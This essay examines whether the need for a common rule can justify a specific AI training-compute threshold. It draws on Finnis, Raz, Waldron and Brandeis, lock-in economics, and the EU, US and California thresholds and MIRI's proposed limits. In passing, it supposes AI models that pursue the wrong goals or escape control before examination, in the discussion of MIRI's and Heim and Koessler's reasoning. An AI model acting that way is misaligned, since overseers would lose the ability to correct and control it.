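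American courts let an agency rely on its own experts when experts disagree. The Department of Energy used an army model of accidental leaks to approve a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, although opposing experts said the model was unsuitable for assessing terrorist attacks. A court upheld the decision, and Vermeule agrees. Deferring to the agency's experts is a reasonable way to divide work between courts and agencies, but whoever appoints those experts may determine the result. If the parties try to appoint the experts most likely to get the threshold right, they will soon be arguing about the threshold again.

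Christiano recommends a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims and experts work out the means. A legislature might decide that duties should cover every model above a certain level of danger, even if some small developers suffer, and ask experts which threshold would achieve this. The experts could then give reasons for 10^25 or 10^26 that didn't depend on their own view of whose interests matter most. But the legislature would still have to choose the level of danger, probably by voting.

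### What a fair procedure justifies

Suppose a legislature debates the two thresholds, votes, and adopts 10^25. If the small developer asks what right the legislature had to override its preference, a good answer is that everyone had an equal say and 10^25 won. But that doesn't explain why duties should begin at 10^25 rather than 10^26. If three members had changed their minds, the legislature might have adopted 10^26 and defended it in the same way.

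The members themselves can't base their votes on the result, because there is no result yet. A member who votes for 10^25 needs some other reason, such as a belief that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations are dangerous. If that side wins the vote, the law will follow that belief even if it is false.

A procedure can sometimes provide evidence that a standard is good. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 people, it will be right about 98 percent of the time. So a large vote on whether models of a certain size are dangerous could be strong evidence if the voters were well informed and thought for themselves. It would be much weaker evidence if they had all read the same company's briefing. If most of them had less than a 50 percent chance of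 being right, a larger vote would make the wrong answer more likely.

In most cases, then, a fair procedure does more to justify the legislature in imposing the standard than to justify the standard itself. The exception is pure coordination, where people don't care which option wins and a coin toss is enough to justify the choice. When people do care, those who lost have a reason to accept that the legislature was entitled to decide, although whether they must also obey is a further question. They have no reason to stop thinking that it chose the wrong number, and they can gather evidence for the next vote.

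## Why a chosen rule may bind, and when to change it

A small developer that opposed the 10^25 threshold and lost the vote must still decide whether to comply. It might do so just to avoid a fine, but the question here is whether it also has a moral reason to follow a rule it believes is wrong.

Most philosophers who think legal authority can supply such a reason call it content-independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the duty comes from who issued the directive, not from what it requires. If an authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to keep to it, as they would have if the limit had been 60. A content-independent reason to comply with a 10^25 threshold would have been just as good a reason to comply with 10^26, so it can't show that 10^25 was the better choice.

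### Finnis and the polluted river

Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, imagines a community choosing among four schemes for a river, each favoured by a quarter of the population. The community could keep the water pure enough to drink. It could let everyone use the river as a free sewer. It could allow unlimited dumping for a fee and spend the money on other sources of drinking water. Or it could allow a little dumping and police it, so that some fish survive and few people fall ill.

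If everyone follows the scheme they prefer, a quarter of them will keep their waste out of the river, but it will still be filthy. Finnis says that no scheme will bring significant benefits if only 25 percent comply. Nearly everyone therefore has to follow one scheme, including the three quarters who wanted something else. He thinks a group can act together only through unanimity or authority. Since these people won't agree about the river, they have to agree to treat somebody's decision as settling the matter.

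The free sewer is a partial exception because it needs much less cooperation than the other schemes. It is also roughly what the community will get if it adopts no scheme. The quarter who favour it may therefore prefer no common rule to any of the other three schemes, and if they do, none of those three is eligible.

This is one reason Finnis thinks game theory's coordination problems are a poor model of law. In the restaurant example, once B knows A is at Luigi's, B doesn't need a duty to go there. Finnis remarks that deviating would be irrational rather than wrong. But a farmer who would rather keep the sewer has a reason to deviate, because dumping waste saves him money whatever his neighbours do.

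Finnis also objects that the model assumes people can rank all the outcomes consistently. Suppose the farmer ranks three schemes in the order A, B, C for water quality; B, C, A for cost; and C, A, B for honest administration. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so he may have no settled preference for game theory to analyze.

Finnis's solution is to have the farmer consider more than the river. The law also protects his farm from damage, makes his customers pay him, and supports the price of his produce. It can do this only because other people accept burdens. The farmer also thinks that voting by elected representatives is a fair way to settle national questions, and he expects the losers to obey when his side wins. He concludes that he should obey when he loses, even if he thinks the law is bad for him and for the country.

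Suppose the river law leaves the farmer 3 units worse off and the rest of the law leaves him 9 better off. He gains 6 overall if he obeys, but would gain 9 if he secretly dumped his waste. Finnis argues that the extra 3 would come from taking advantage of people who put up with laws they dislike, not that obeying serves the farmer's interests best.

According to Finnis, before the river law passes, the farmer has no sufficient reason to give in to a campaign for clean water or to copy neighbours who have already stopped dumping. Once the law passes, he has a reason to comply whichever scheme it contains. Similarly, the small developer has no duty to follow the 10^25 threshold while it is only a proposal. After the vote, it has a duty of fairness to comply, just as the large developer would have had if 10^26 had been chosen. Finnis says the question for legal theory is how people are to coordinate,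 not which decision is right, and he doubts that there is usually a single correct decision.

His view also implies that a developer may ignore a standard that its competitors have adopted among themselves, unless it promised to follow it.

### What Raz thinks the law adds

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replied to Finnis in the same issue of the journal, in *The Obligation to Obey* (1985). The river example was originally Raz's. He had argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people have a moral reason to help keep a river clean if enough others are doing so, regardless of whether the others began because of a law, a campaign or a habit that arose on its own.

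In his reply, Raz imagines the river ten years after the law passed. If everyone has forgotten the scheme, a farmer who obeys it does no good, apart from avoiding penalties or misunderstandings. If everyone follows it, he has a reason to join in. The law is the same in both cases, so Raz concludes that the reason must come from the practice.

Raz thinks the law can be useful. In another of his examples, everyone has barbecues in a beauty spot, and the damage is so bad that one person's restraint would make no difference. Then the government bans barbecues except in a few places. People can now expect others to stop, so their own restraint may help, and Raz agrees that they have an obligation to obey. The ban creates this obligation by changing what other people are likely to do.

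A common format for incident reports would work in much the same way. If nine developers use the format the law requires, the tenth should too, so that analysts can compare all the reports, but switching while the other nine keep their old formats would help nobody. Raz contrasts such rules with laws against murder or reckless risks, where the reason to comply doesn't depend on how many others do.

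Raz adds that laws have to be simple enough for people to understand and officials to enforce. Someone who understands a law's purpose may therefore have reason to do more than it requires, or no reason to follow some part of it. A compute threshold is such a simplification. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, a developer should still take precautions with a model that used 9 × 10^24 but is good at designing weapons. On Raz's view, a developer whose model is just over the threshold but can only forecast the weather may have no moral reason to do the safety paperwork, although it still has a legal duty to do it.

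But many developers will think their model is like the weather model. Raz accepts that temptation and bias distort people's judgment, but he points out that legislators make mistakes too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), he thinks an authority is normally justified by showing that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they obey it than if they judge for themselves. A regulator that understands AI risks better than a start-up could then have authority over the start-up, but not over the world's leading expert on those risks.

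The encyclopedia also reports two common objections to this account. One is that it makes authority too much like expert advice, which people are free to ignore even when that is foolish. The other is that it pays too little attention to whether the authority decided democratically. A more practical problem with AI is that the developer that knows most about a model usually also has the largest financial stake in it.

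### Does fairness require obedience?

Raz makes two main objections to Finnis's argument from fairness. Finnis says that the law presents itself as a "seamless web", whose subjects may not pick which parts to follow. Raz replies that this describes what the law claims, and that people have to accept the claim only if they already have a duty to obey. He also argues that it can't be unfair to do something harmless, and that many breaches of the law harm no one.

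The philosopher Robert Nozick raised another difficulty for arguments of this kind. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neighbours take turns entertaining the area over a loudspeaker. A resident who enjoys the broadcasts but never asked for them doesn't seem to owe the others a turn. Defenders of the fairness argument reply that a legal order is different because nobody can live a satisfactory life without one.

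This is a good reply, and it helps Finnis because his farmer depends on the whole legal system. But it shows only that the farmer owes a fair share of the effort, which may not require obeying every law. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who sends the money she owes in tax to Oxfam. She may be wrong, but she isn't keeping the money for herself while others pay. Similarly, a developer that skips the required paperwork and spends the money on extra safety tests isn't obviously taking advantage of anyone.

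Duke (2013) argues that Finnis is vulnerable to Raz's objections because Finnis treats the common good as a means to the good of individuals. If the common good is only a means, anyone who finds another means has no need of the law. Duke suggests that Finnis could instead treat the common good as part of each person's own good, although he admits that more people would dispute this view.

Finnis and Raz disagree most sharply about a scheme that is popular but bad. Raz thinks people should contribute to valuable cooperation, so if the farmer is right that the scheme does more harm than good, it is hard to see why the practice would bind him. Finnis thinks the farmer should comply anyway. Raz is more convincing about the law that everyone has forgotten. But people who lose a vote often believe that the winning rule does more harm than good, and Finnis at least offers them a reason to comply.

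For Raz, the reason to follow a specific threshold can therefore grow or weaken after the threshold is adopted. When the law passes, the reason depends on how likely other developers are to comply, and ten years later it depends on whether they do. Throughout, it also depends on whether their compliance does any good.

### Does coordination need authority?

Before this exchange between Finnis and Raz, the legal philosopher Leslie Green had criticised coordination accounts of law in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983). Finnis replied that the criticism was irrelevant because it applied only to coordination problems in the narrow sense used in game theory.

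Green's later doubts are harder to set aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, it is uncertain how far people need to defer to an authority to cooperate, since the law can sometimes help them just by providing information or changing their incentives. An announcement can be enough to coordinate developers who want to share a threshold, and a penalty can be enough to get developers in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. Neither group needs to believe that the government has a right to its obedience.

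Penalties are expensive and inspectors can't watch every farm, so cooperation is probably easier if people think they have a duty to obey. But this shows only that the belief is useful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a further criticism to Green and Raz. The need to contribute to a joint effort gives people an ordinary reason, which they can weigh against their other reasons. But many philosophers think that authorities claim to give people a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of those other reasons instead of competing with them. For example, if a manager tells an employee to do one task before another, the employee isn't supposed to reconsider which order would be more efficient.

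Suppose a developer's contribution to a reporting scheme has a moral weight of 5, and the burden of complying has a weight of 6. If the developer's reason to contribute is an ordinary one, the burden outweighs it, and the developer needn't comply. If the reason is pre-emptive and covers burdens of this kind, the burden doesn't count. A coordination argument can show that the contribution has a weight of 5, but not that the developer should ignore the burden. The argument is therefore weakest for the parties that a rule burdens most, who are often the ones that opposed it.

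The 5 may also be smaller than it looks. Legal systems survive some disobedience, as Green has pointed out, and a river with a hundred farms along it will hardly be dirtier if one of them cheats. But the reason to contribute may be stronger for AI developers because there are fewer of them. If only five companies train models above a threshold, the scheme loses a fifth of its members when one drops out.

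None of this counts for or against adopting a particular threshold. If Green is right, the developer should look at what has changed after adoption, such as its competitors' behavior and the penalty. Those changes may give it enough reason to comply.

### Respecting a decision one opposed

Waldron defends majority voting as a fair way to decide, and he gives the losers another reason to respect the result. People who disagree find it hard to act together, so when they manage to make a law, it is a fragile achievement. Their decision therefore deserves respect, even from those who would have decided differently. On this view, disagreement is part of the reason to respect the law.

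Latham-Gambi thinks Waldron conflates two features of law: it expresses a collective decision, and it settles disagreements so that people can coordinate. He argues that the duty to respect the law can't depend on its settling disagreements, because people have this duty even when they disagree about what the law says.

His example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case about a man who murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The New York judges agreed that, as a matter of justice, he shouldn't inherit, but they disagreed about whether the law allowed him to. Turning to the law created a disagreement, but the judges still had to work out what it required.

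Latham-Gambi concludes that Waldron's argument really rests on commitment to the political community. Someone who obeys a law she voted against shows that she still regards the decision as "ours". This applies even if the law is vague. If it is unclear whether a second round of training counts towards a threshold, a developer should try in good faith to work out what the law means rather than just adopt whichever reading keeps its model below the threshold.

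*Riggs* shows that the law can deserve respect without settling every dispute, but not that settling disputes is irrelevant. A defender of Waldron could say that people should respect unclear laws because a general habit of respecting the law settles most disputes. If people obeyed only clear laws, many would decide that the laws they disliked were unclear.

Commitment to a community also gives a reason only to people who have it. Raz describes a similar attitude, which he calls respect for law and which resembles loyalty to a friend. People who identify with a community that deserves it can acquire an obligation to obey through such respect. But he doesn't think people have a duty to identify with their country, and many don't. A Californian company that sells its models in Europe isn't a member of the European political community. Finnis's argument might still apply to the company, because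 European courts enforce its contracts.

On either Waldron's or Latham-Gambi's account, people have this reason to respect a threshold only once their community adopts it, and they would have had the same reason to respect a different number if the community had adopted that instead. They can respect the threshold and still object to it. Latham-Gambi cites the Scottish National Party, which wants Scotland to leave the United Kingdom but takes part in the British Parliament without trying to disrupt it.

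Breaking the law to force a change is different. Raz opposes his government's policy on nuclear power, but thinks it would be wrong to block the roads to the building sites. Doing so, he thinks, would encourage others to use force against government policies too, and make it harder for a reasonably just government to do its job. A developer that openly defied a threshold to get it repealed could do similar damage.

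### "Settled right"

Once a rule is in force, people make plans around it, which gives them another reason to leave it alone. In *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932), a tax case, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that it usually matters more that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right".

Brandeis was explaining why courts usually follow their earlier decisions, and he limited the principle, so his remark does not justify every threshold that a legislature adopts. He said that the principle commonly holds even for serious mistakes, provided that the legislature can correct them. If the Court misreads the Constitution, correction by legislation is practically impossible, and he noted that the Court had often overruled itself in such cases. He was writing in dissent, and the Court overruled the majority's decision six years later.

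A compute threshold in an ordinary statute meets Brandeis's condition because the legislature can amend it next year, but a threshold in a treaty that needs every member's consent to amend may not, because a single government could block a correction. Getting a rule right at the start matters more the harder it will be to change.

A mistake that the legislature can correct may still hurt people before it is corrected. If models just below the threshold turn out to be dangerous, an amendment two years later will not help the people they have already harmed. Brandeis's remark is most persuasive when a mistake would mainly cause inconvenience, as with the format of a report.

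### How a rule in force gains an advantage

Economists call it lock-in when people keep a standard because others' reliance on it has made it costly to change. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) and *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986).

Suppose ten developers all use the same reporting format. Each gets a benefit of 1 for every other developer that uses its format, so each gets 9. Then someone invents a better format that gives its users an extra 3. If all ten switch, each will get 12. But a developer that switches alone will get only 3, because no one else can read its reports.

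The old format's only advantage is that people already use it. If the developers had been choosing a format for the first time, they would all have wanted the new one. Now each should wait until at least four others have switched, because a developer that joins four others gets 4 + 3 = 7, while one that stays with the remaining five gets 5.

Farrell and Saloner found that an industry won't get stuck this way if all the companies prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, because each can then count on the rest to follow. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, they may all wait for someone else to move first, even though all would be better off switching. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. They also found that newcomers can instead rush to a new technology and strand people who had invested in the old one.

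A legislature can solve the waiting problem by setting a date on which everyone must switch. But developers would still have to convert their records, retrain their staff and perhaps repeat some tests, and officials would have to learn the new format.

### When a change pays

Suppose switching to a better rule costs 10 in total, and the better rule gains 3 a year compared with the old one. The gains take three years and four months to cover the cost. If the better rule will be obsolete in two years, it will gain only 6, so the legislature should keep the old rule.

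The legislature could be right to keep the old rule even if it was wrong to adopt it. Suppose both rules had been available at the beginning, when no one relied on either. Choosing the better rule would have gained 3 a year with nothing lost to switching, so it would have been worth 6 even if the rule had lasted only two years.

The old rule's survival does not prove that its supporters were right, though they may take it that way. If the legislature had adopted the better rule instead, the difficulty of switching would have kept that one in place too.

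The calculation also leaves out who bears the costs and who receives the gains. Suppose developers would bear the whole cost of 10 and the public would receive the gain of 3 a year. Keeping the old rule for the last two years then saves developers 10 and costs the public 6. The total favours keeping it, but the public could reasonably object to giving up 6 to save developers money. Developers could pay the public 6 and still be ahead by 4, but without that payment the public bears the loss.

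Some reliance deserves less weight than the rest. A factory on Finnis's river may have built all its drains to empty into the water, making a ban on dumping very expensive for it. It has a fair claim to some time to adjust if it built them when dumping was lawful and nobody knew of any harm, but a much weaker one if it built them after the community had announced a ban, or to make the ban look too expensive.

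### Review dates and powers to amend

Reliance on a rule builds up over time, so the timing of a legislature's review matters. Suppose a reporting rule will be useful for five years, and a better version would add 3 units of benefit a year. Switching would lose 4 units at the start, plus 2 for each year that people have relied on the old version.

| Time of switch | Cost of switching | Gain over the remaining years | Net result |
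|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| After 1 year | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| After 2 years | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| After 3 years | 10 | 6 | −4 |

Reviewers in the first or second year would find the change worth making. After three years, they would face the situation in the earlier example, with a cost of 10 and only two years left, and would recommend keeping the old rule. Legislators who set a late review date therefore partly decide the review's outcome in advance. They might still have a good reason to wait, since they may not know after one year which version is better.

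With a review date, people also know how long they can safely rely on a rule. A developer that knows the threshold may change in two years can build a record system that is easy to adjust. But if reviews are so frequent that developers expect the rule to change every few months, they will put off organising their work around it, and the common rule will lose much of its value.

The type of review clause also matters if legislators can't agree. Under an ordinary review clause, the old rule stays in force. Under a sunset clause, it expires unless the legislature renews it, so a party that prefers no rule can end the rule by stalling. The small developer that gets 5 without a common rule would strongly favor a sunset clause.

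Legislators can lower the cost of a change by leaving existing models under the old rule. In the two-year example, suppose this cuts the cost from 10 to 4. The gains then cover the cost after one year and four months, and the net gain over two years is 6 − 4 = 2. But the new rule may do less good if it doesn't cover existing models. If it gains only 2 a year instead of 3, the change will only break even over the two years.

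A legislature can also let an agency amend the rule without a new law, as the EU has done by allowing the Commission to change its compute threshold. This helps meet Brandeis's condition that someone be able to correct a mistake, and so makes it more reasonable to adopt an uncertain number now. But an agency that can lower a threshold when models become more dangerous can usually also raise it when developers complain, and developers and the public will disagree about the new number for the same reasons as before.

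## What supports a compute threshold and its number

A legislature that adopts a compute threshold makes four choices: to have a sharp line, to define it by training compute, to set it at a particular number, and to attach particular duties to the models above it. Debates about amending a threshold are usually about the number. The need for a common rule may support one of these choices without supporting the others.

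Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide the problem similarly, but start by asking which risks a law should counter and which models could pose them. These questions matter because a compute threshold suits only some risks. A legislature that wants to stop employers from using biased hiring software should regulate how employers use it, however much compute went into the model.

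### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) notes that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

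Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the less strict of the two. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

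| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and more than $100 million in compute costs | Stricter than those in SB 53 |
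| SB 53 | 10^26, with a further test of $500 million in revenue | Publish information about the model, report critical safety incidents |

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

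### Why have a sharp line?

The coordination argument is strongest for the choice to use a compute threshold. The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer, its customers and the European Commission could each apply that test honestly and get different answers. They will nearly always agree on whether training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer can work that out before it starts training.

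Officials could also give everyone the same answer by publishing a list of the models that the law covers, and people could rely on the list as easily as on a compute threshold. But officials would have to find out about a model before they could list it, so the developer might learn of its duties only after training. The case for a threshold over a list therefore depends on how much it matters that developers know their duties before they train.

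A threshold also misclassifies some models near it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds do not. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations is below the EU's threshold, and one trained with 1.01 × 10^25 is above it, although the second used only 2 percent more compute.

The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold so that it can correct mistakes. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk. California's definition of a frontier model has no such exceptions. Developers in California can therefore be more certain whether the rules cover them, while European officials can correct more mistakes. A legislature choosing between these approaches needs to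 know how much harm the mistakes do, which depends on the AI models rather than on coordination.

### Why measure training compute?

Heim and Koessler begin their case for compute as a metric with scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found in how models improve with size. As developers use more compute, a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) tends to fall. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. More people also rely on them, so failures matter more.

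Each of these links is imperfect, so the connection between compute and risk is weaker than any single link. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, an invented figure, and nothing else connected compute with risk, their overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. This shows why Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk even though they recommend using it.

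Proponents recommend a compute threshold largely because compute is easy to measure. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from the model's design and the amount of data, which it has to do anyway to plan its budget. Outsiders can check the estimate too. An NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of them running at full speed for a week. A company that rents out chips can see that a customer is using that many without seeing the model or its training data. It is also hard to get around the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods generally produce a weaker model with less compute.

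Some of these advantages matter for coordination. People can't follow a common rule if they disagree about whether it applies, so the need for a common rule is a reason against metrics that give different people different answers. But many useless metrics would pass this test. For example, everyone could agree on which models began training on a Tuesday, and a law that covered only those models would do nothing for safety. Compute is a better metric than the day of the week because it is connected with risk, and evidence for that connection has to come from AI research.

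The AI researcher Sara Hooker disputes that evidence. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. They reply that she overlooks a threshold's purpose. In their view, it should be an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and later tests should be used to determine what precautions each model needs.

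A crude filter can be useful for deciding which models to test. In a fictional set of 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous, and a compute threshold picks out 50 models that include 9 of those 10. If developers must test every model above the threshold, they test 50 models instead of 1,000 and miss one dangerous model. A law banning all 50 would miss the same model and also stop 41 harmless ones.

This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude proxy, but a weaker one to the complaint about obsolescence. The filter works only while most of the dangerous models are above the line, and capability can rise without more training compute. Bommasani and colleagues mention several ways, such as letting a finished model compute more when it answers a question, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If 5 of the 10 dangerous models were below the line, testing the 50 above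 it would give people false confidence.

### What matters and what can be measured

Bommasani and colleagues describe a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure in practice. They distinguish four kinds of threshold and give examples from other areas of law:

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When an AI developer would know |
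|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Employers with at most 10 workers needn't keep certain injury records | Before training |
| The cost of development, such as compute | Some plants need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model, such as its score on a hacking test | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
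| The impact, such as the number of users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties | After release |

They advise legislators to start with the aim of the law. If legislators are worried about hacking, the natural threshold is a score on a hacking test. But the developer would learn the score only after training, when it would be too late to require better security during training. Researchers also disagree about which tests to trust. Legislators worried about hacking might therefore still choose a compute threshold, because they can measure compute in time.

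It also matters that outsiders can measure whether a company meets the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders can't tell whether a company is ignoring the rule or has no duties under it.

They conclude that compute should not be the only test, and that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They also want legislators to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. This is sensible, because if compute stops tracking risk, lowering the threshold would catch more harmless models without reliably catching the dangerous ones.

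Legislators who agree to measure compute still have to decide which compute counts. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, count the main training run, the generation of artificial training data, and later fine-tuning. California also counts fine-tuning and other material modifications. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because the scaling laws describe it and because downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They add that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, though they know of a case where it took 14 percent.

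Whether fine-tuning counts toward the total could decide whether a model is covered. If the main run takes 9.5 × 10^24 operations and fine-tuning adds 10 percent, the total is 1.045 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The main run alone is below it.

Neither method captures how much fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer might therefore add 1 percent to its count and gain as much capability as it would from ten times the compute, which is the difference between the European and Californian thresholds. Everyone should count in the same way, but this won't make the count a better guide to what a model can do.

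### Where the numbers came from

American officials settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and European negotiators had settled on 10^25 by that December. Many proposals used the largest existing models, such as GPT-4, as their reference point. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Some proposals aimed to cover models like it, and Pistillo and colleagues place the EU's threshold in this group. Others aimed to cover only models larger than any that companies had released. A threshold of 10^26 did this, since it was about five times the estimate for GPT-4 and no known model had reached it when Pistillo and colleagues wrote. One witness before the US Senate proposed 10^27.

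Heim and Koessler explain why a legislature might choose a high or a lower threshold. Models beyond the current frontier are few and the most likely to have unexpected dangerous capabilities, so a high threshold concentrates attention where it is most useful. A lower threshold makes sense if the best existing models already show warning signs, or if governments want to check what companies say about them. A threshold below the frontier gives a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models will turn out to be harmless.

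These are reasons for a particular number, or at least a particular power of ten, but they depend on how dangerous one thinks the models between the thresholds are. In a simplified example, the duties cost $2 million per model and would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Covering a model is then worthwhile if its chance of causing the disaster is above 0.2 percent.

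Two legislators could agree completely about the value of having a single threshold and still prefer different numbers. One who puts the chance at 1 percent expects the duties to prevent $10 million of damage per model and prefers 10^25. Another who puts it at 0.01 percent expects them to prevent only $100,000 and prefers 10^26.

The history of the EU's threshold also suggests that more than one number would have met the need for a common line. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports that negotiators may have lowered the threshold from above 10^26 in an earlier draft. If they did, something other than the need for a common line must have persuaded them, because that need was just as great under the earlier draft.

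The reasons for each number support only a rough range. It's hard to imagine evidence that 10^25 is better than 1.3 × 10^25. Legislators can just pick a round number within a range that narrow, but they need a reason to choose between 10^25 and 10^26.

### A number derived from a view of risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, has drafted an international agreement with much lower limits. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, which officials could monitor and pause. People could keep using existing models, including those that exceed these limits.

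MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how it arrived at these figures. Ideally the agreement would limit capabilities, but nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when the model may be impossible to contain. Nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take. Scaling laws are little help, because they predict a model's loss rather than what it can do in the world, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

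MIRI also thinks the best current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. Some companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore puts the limit well below the frontier.

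The limit also accounts for expected progress in algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and it expects an agreement to take one or two years. By then, a model trained with 10^24 operations would be as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 when MIRI wrote. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is within that range.

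Other considerations favor higher numbers. MIRI doesn't want to give up the benefits of AI unnecessarily, and it set the lower limit high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Larger training runs are also easier to detect. Someone secretly using 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, a newer model than the A100, would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, but MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find so few chips.

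Unlike "We need a rule, so this rule", this argument has a main premise that supports some numbers over others. If crossing an unknown line would be catastrophic and irreversible, a limit of 10^24 is better than one of 10^26. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that people could control it, will reject the premise and see the limit as giving up a great deal for no benefit. They might still want a treaty with some common limit.

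However, the premise doesn't support 10^24 specifically. Uncertainty is an equally good reason to be more cautious and choose 10^23. MIRI calls its numbers a best guess and says it isn't tied to them, and the draft allows for changes.

### Which duties should follow?

A developer that crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 has to test and report, while one that crossed the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's agreement would have to stop. MIRI's limit is therefore much more than ten times as strict, and it makes little sense to compare the two numbers without comparing the duties attached to them.

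Heim and Koessler suggest that cruder metrics should trigger lighter duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds, other things being equal. In the example with 1,000 models, it therefore seems reasonable to test the 50 models above the threshold but not to ban them. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, such as securing a model against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

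MIRI attaches the strictest duty to the lowest compute threshold, the opposite of what Heim and Koessler recommend. They disagree mostly about whether there will be time for a second test. Heim and Koessler's filter depends on developers being able to train a model, examine it, and then decide what precautions it needs. If a model could escape control before anyone examined it, stopping 41 harmless models might be justified.

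The need for a common rule can help settle a duty's details, or persuade companies to accept a duty if their rivals have it too. But it doesn't show that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations needs testing, or that testing is enough. To show this, legislators need evidence about what tests can find and what developers do with the results.

Legislatures also have to decide who will see the information, and two that agree on the line, the metric and the number could still disagree about this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that SB 53 has developers publish reports on their websites, whereas the AI Act has them disclose similar information directly to regulators.

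### How many models are above each line?

A fixed number doesn't have a fixed effect, because developers use more compute every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would be above each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that developers would spend on training models for release, and divided this among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions. These are the median results, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

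| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The research organisation Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 for 2024, very close to the median. In April 2025 the counts were about 30 above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is within the interval.

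Kumar and Manning also checked that their method would have given the right range for each year from 2020 to 2023. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since they used data from those years to build the forecast.

The table doesn't show how many models a law will cover. EU law won't apply to models that are available only in China, for instance, and it may not apply to image generators. But it might apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast doesn't count.

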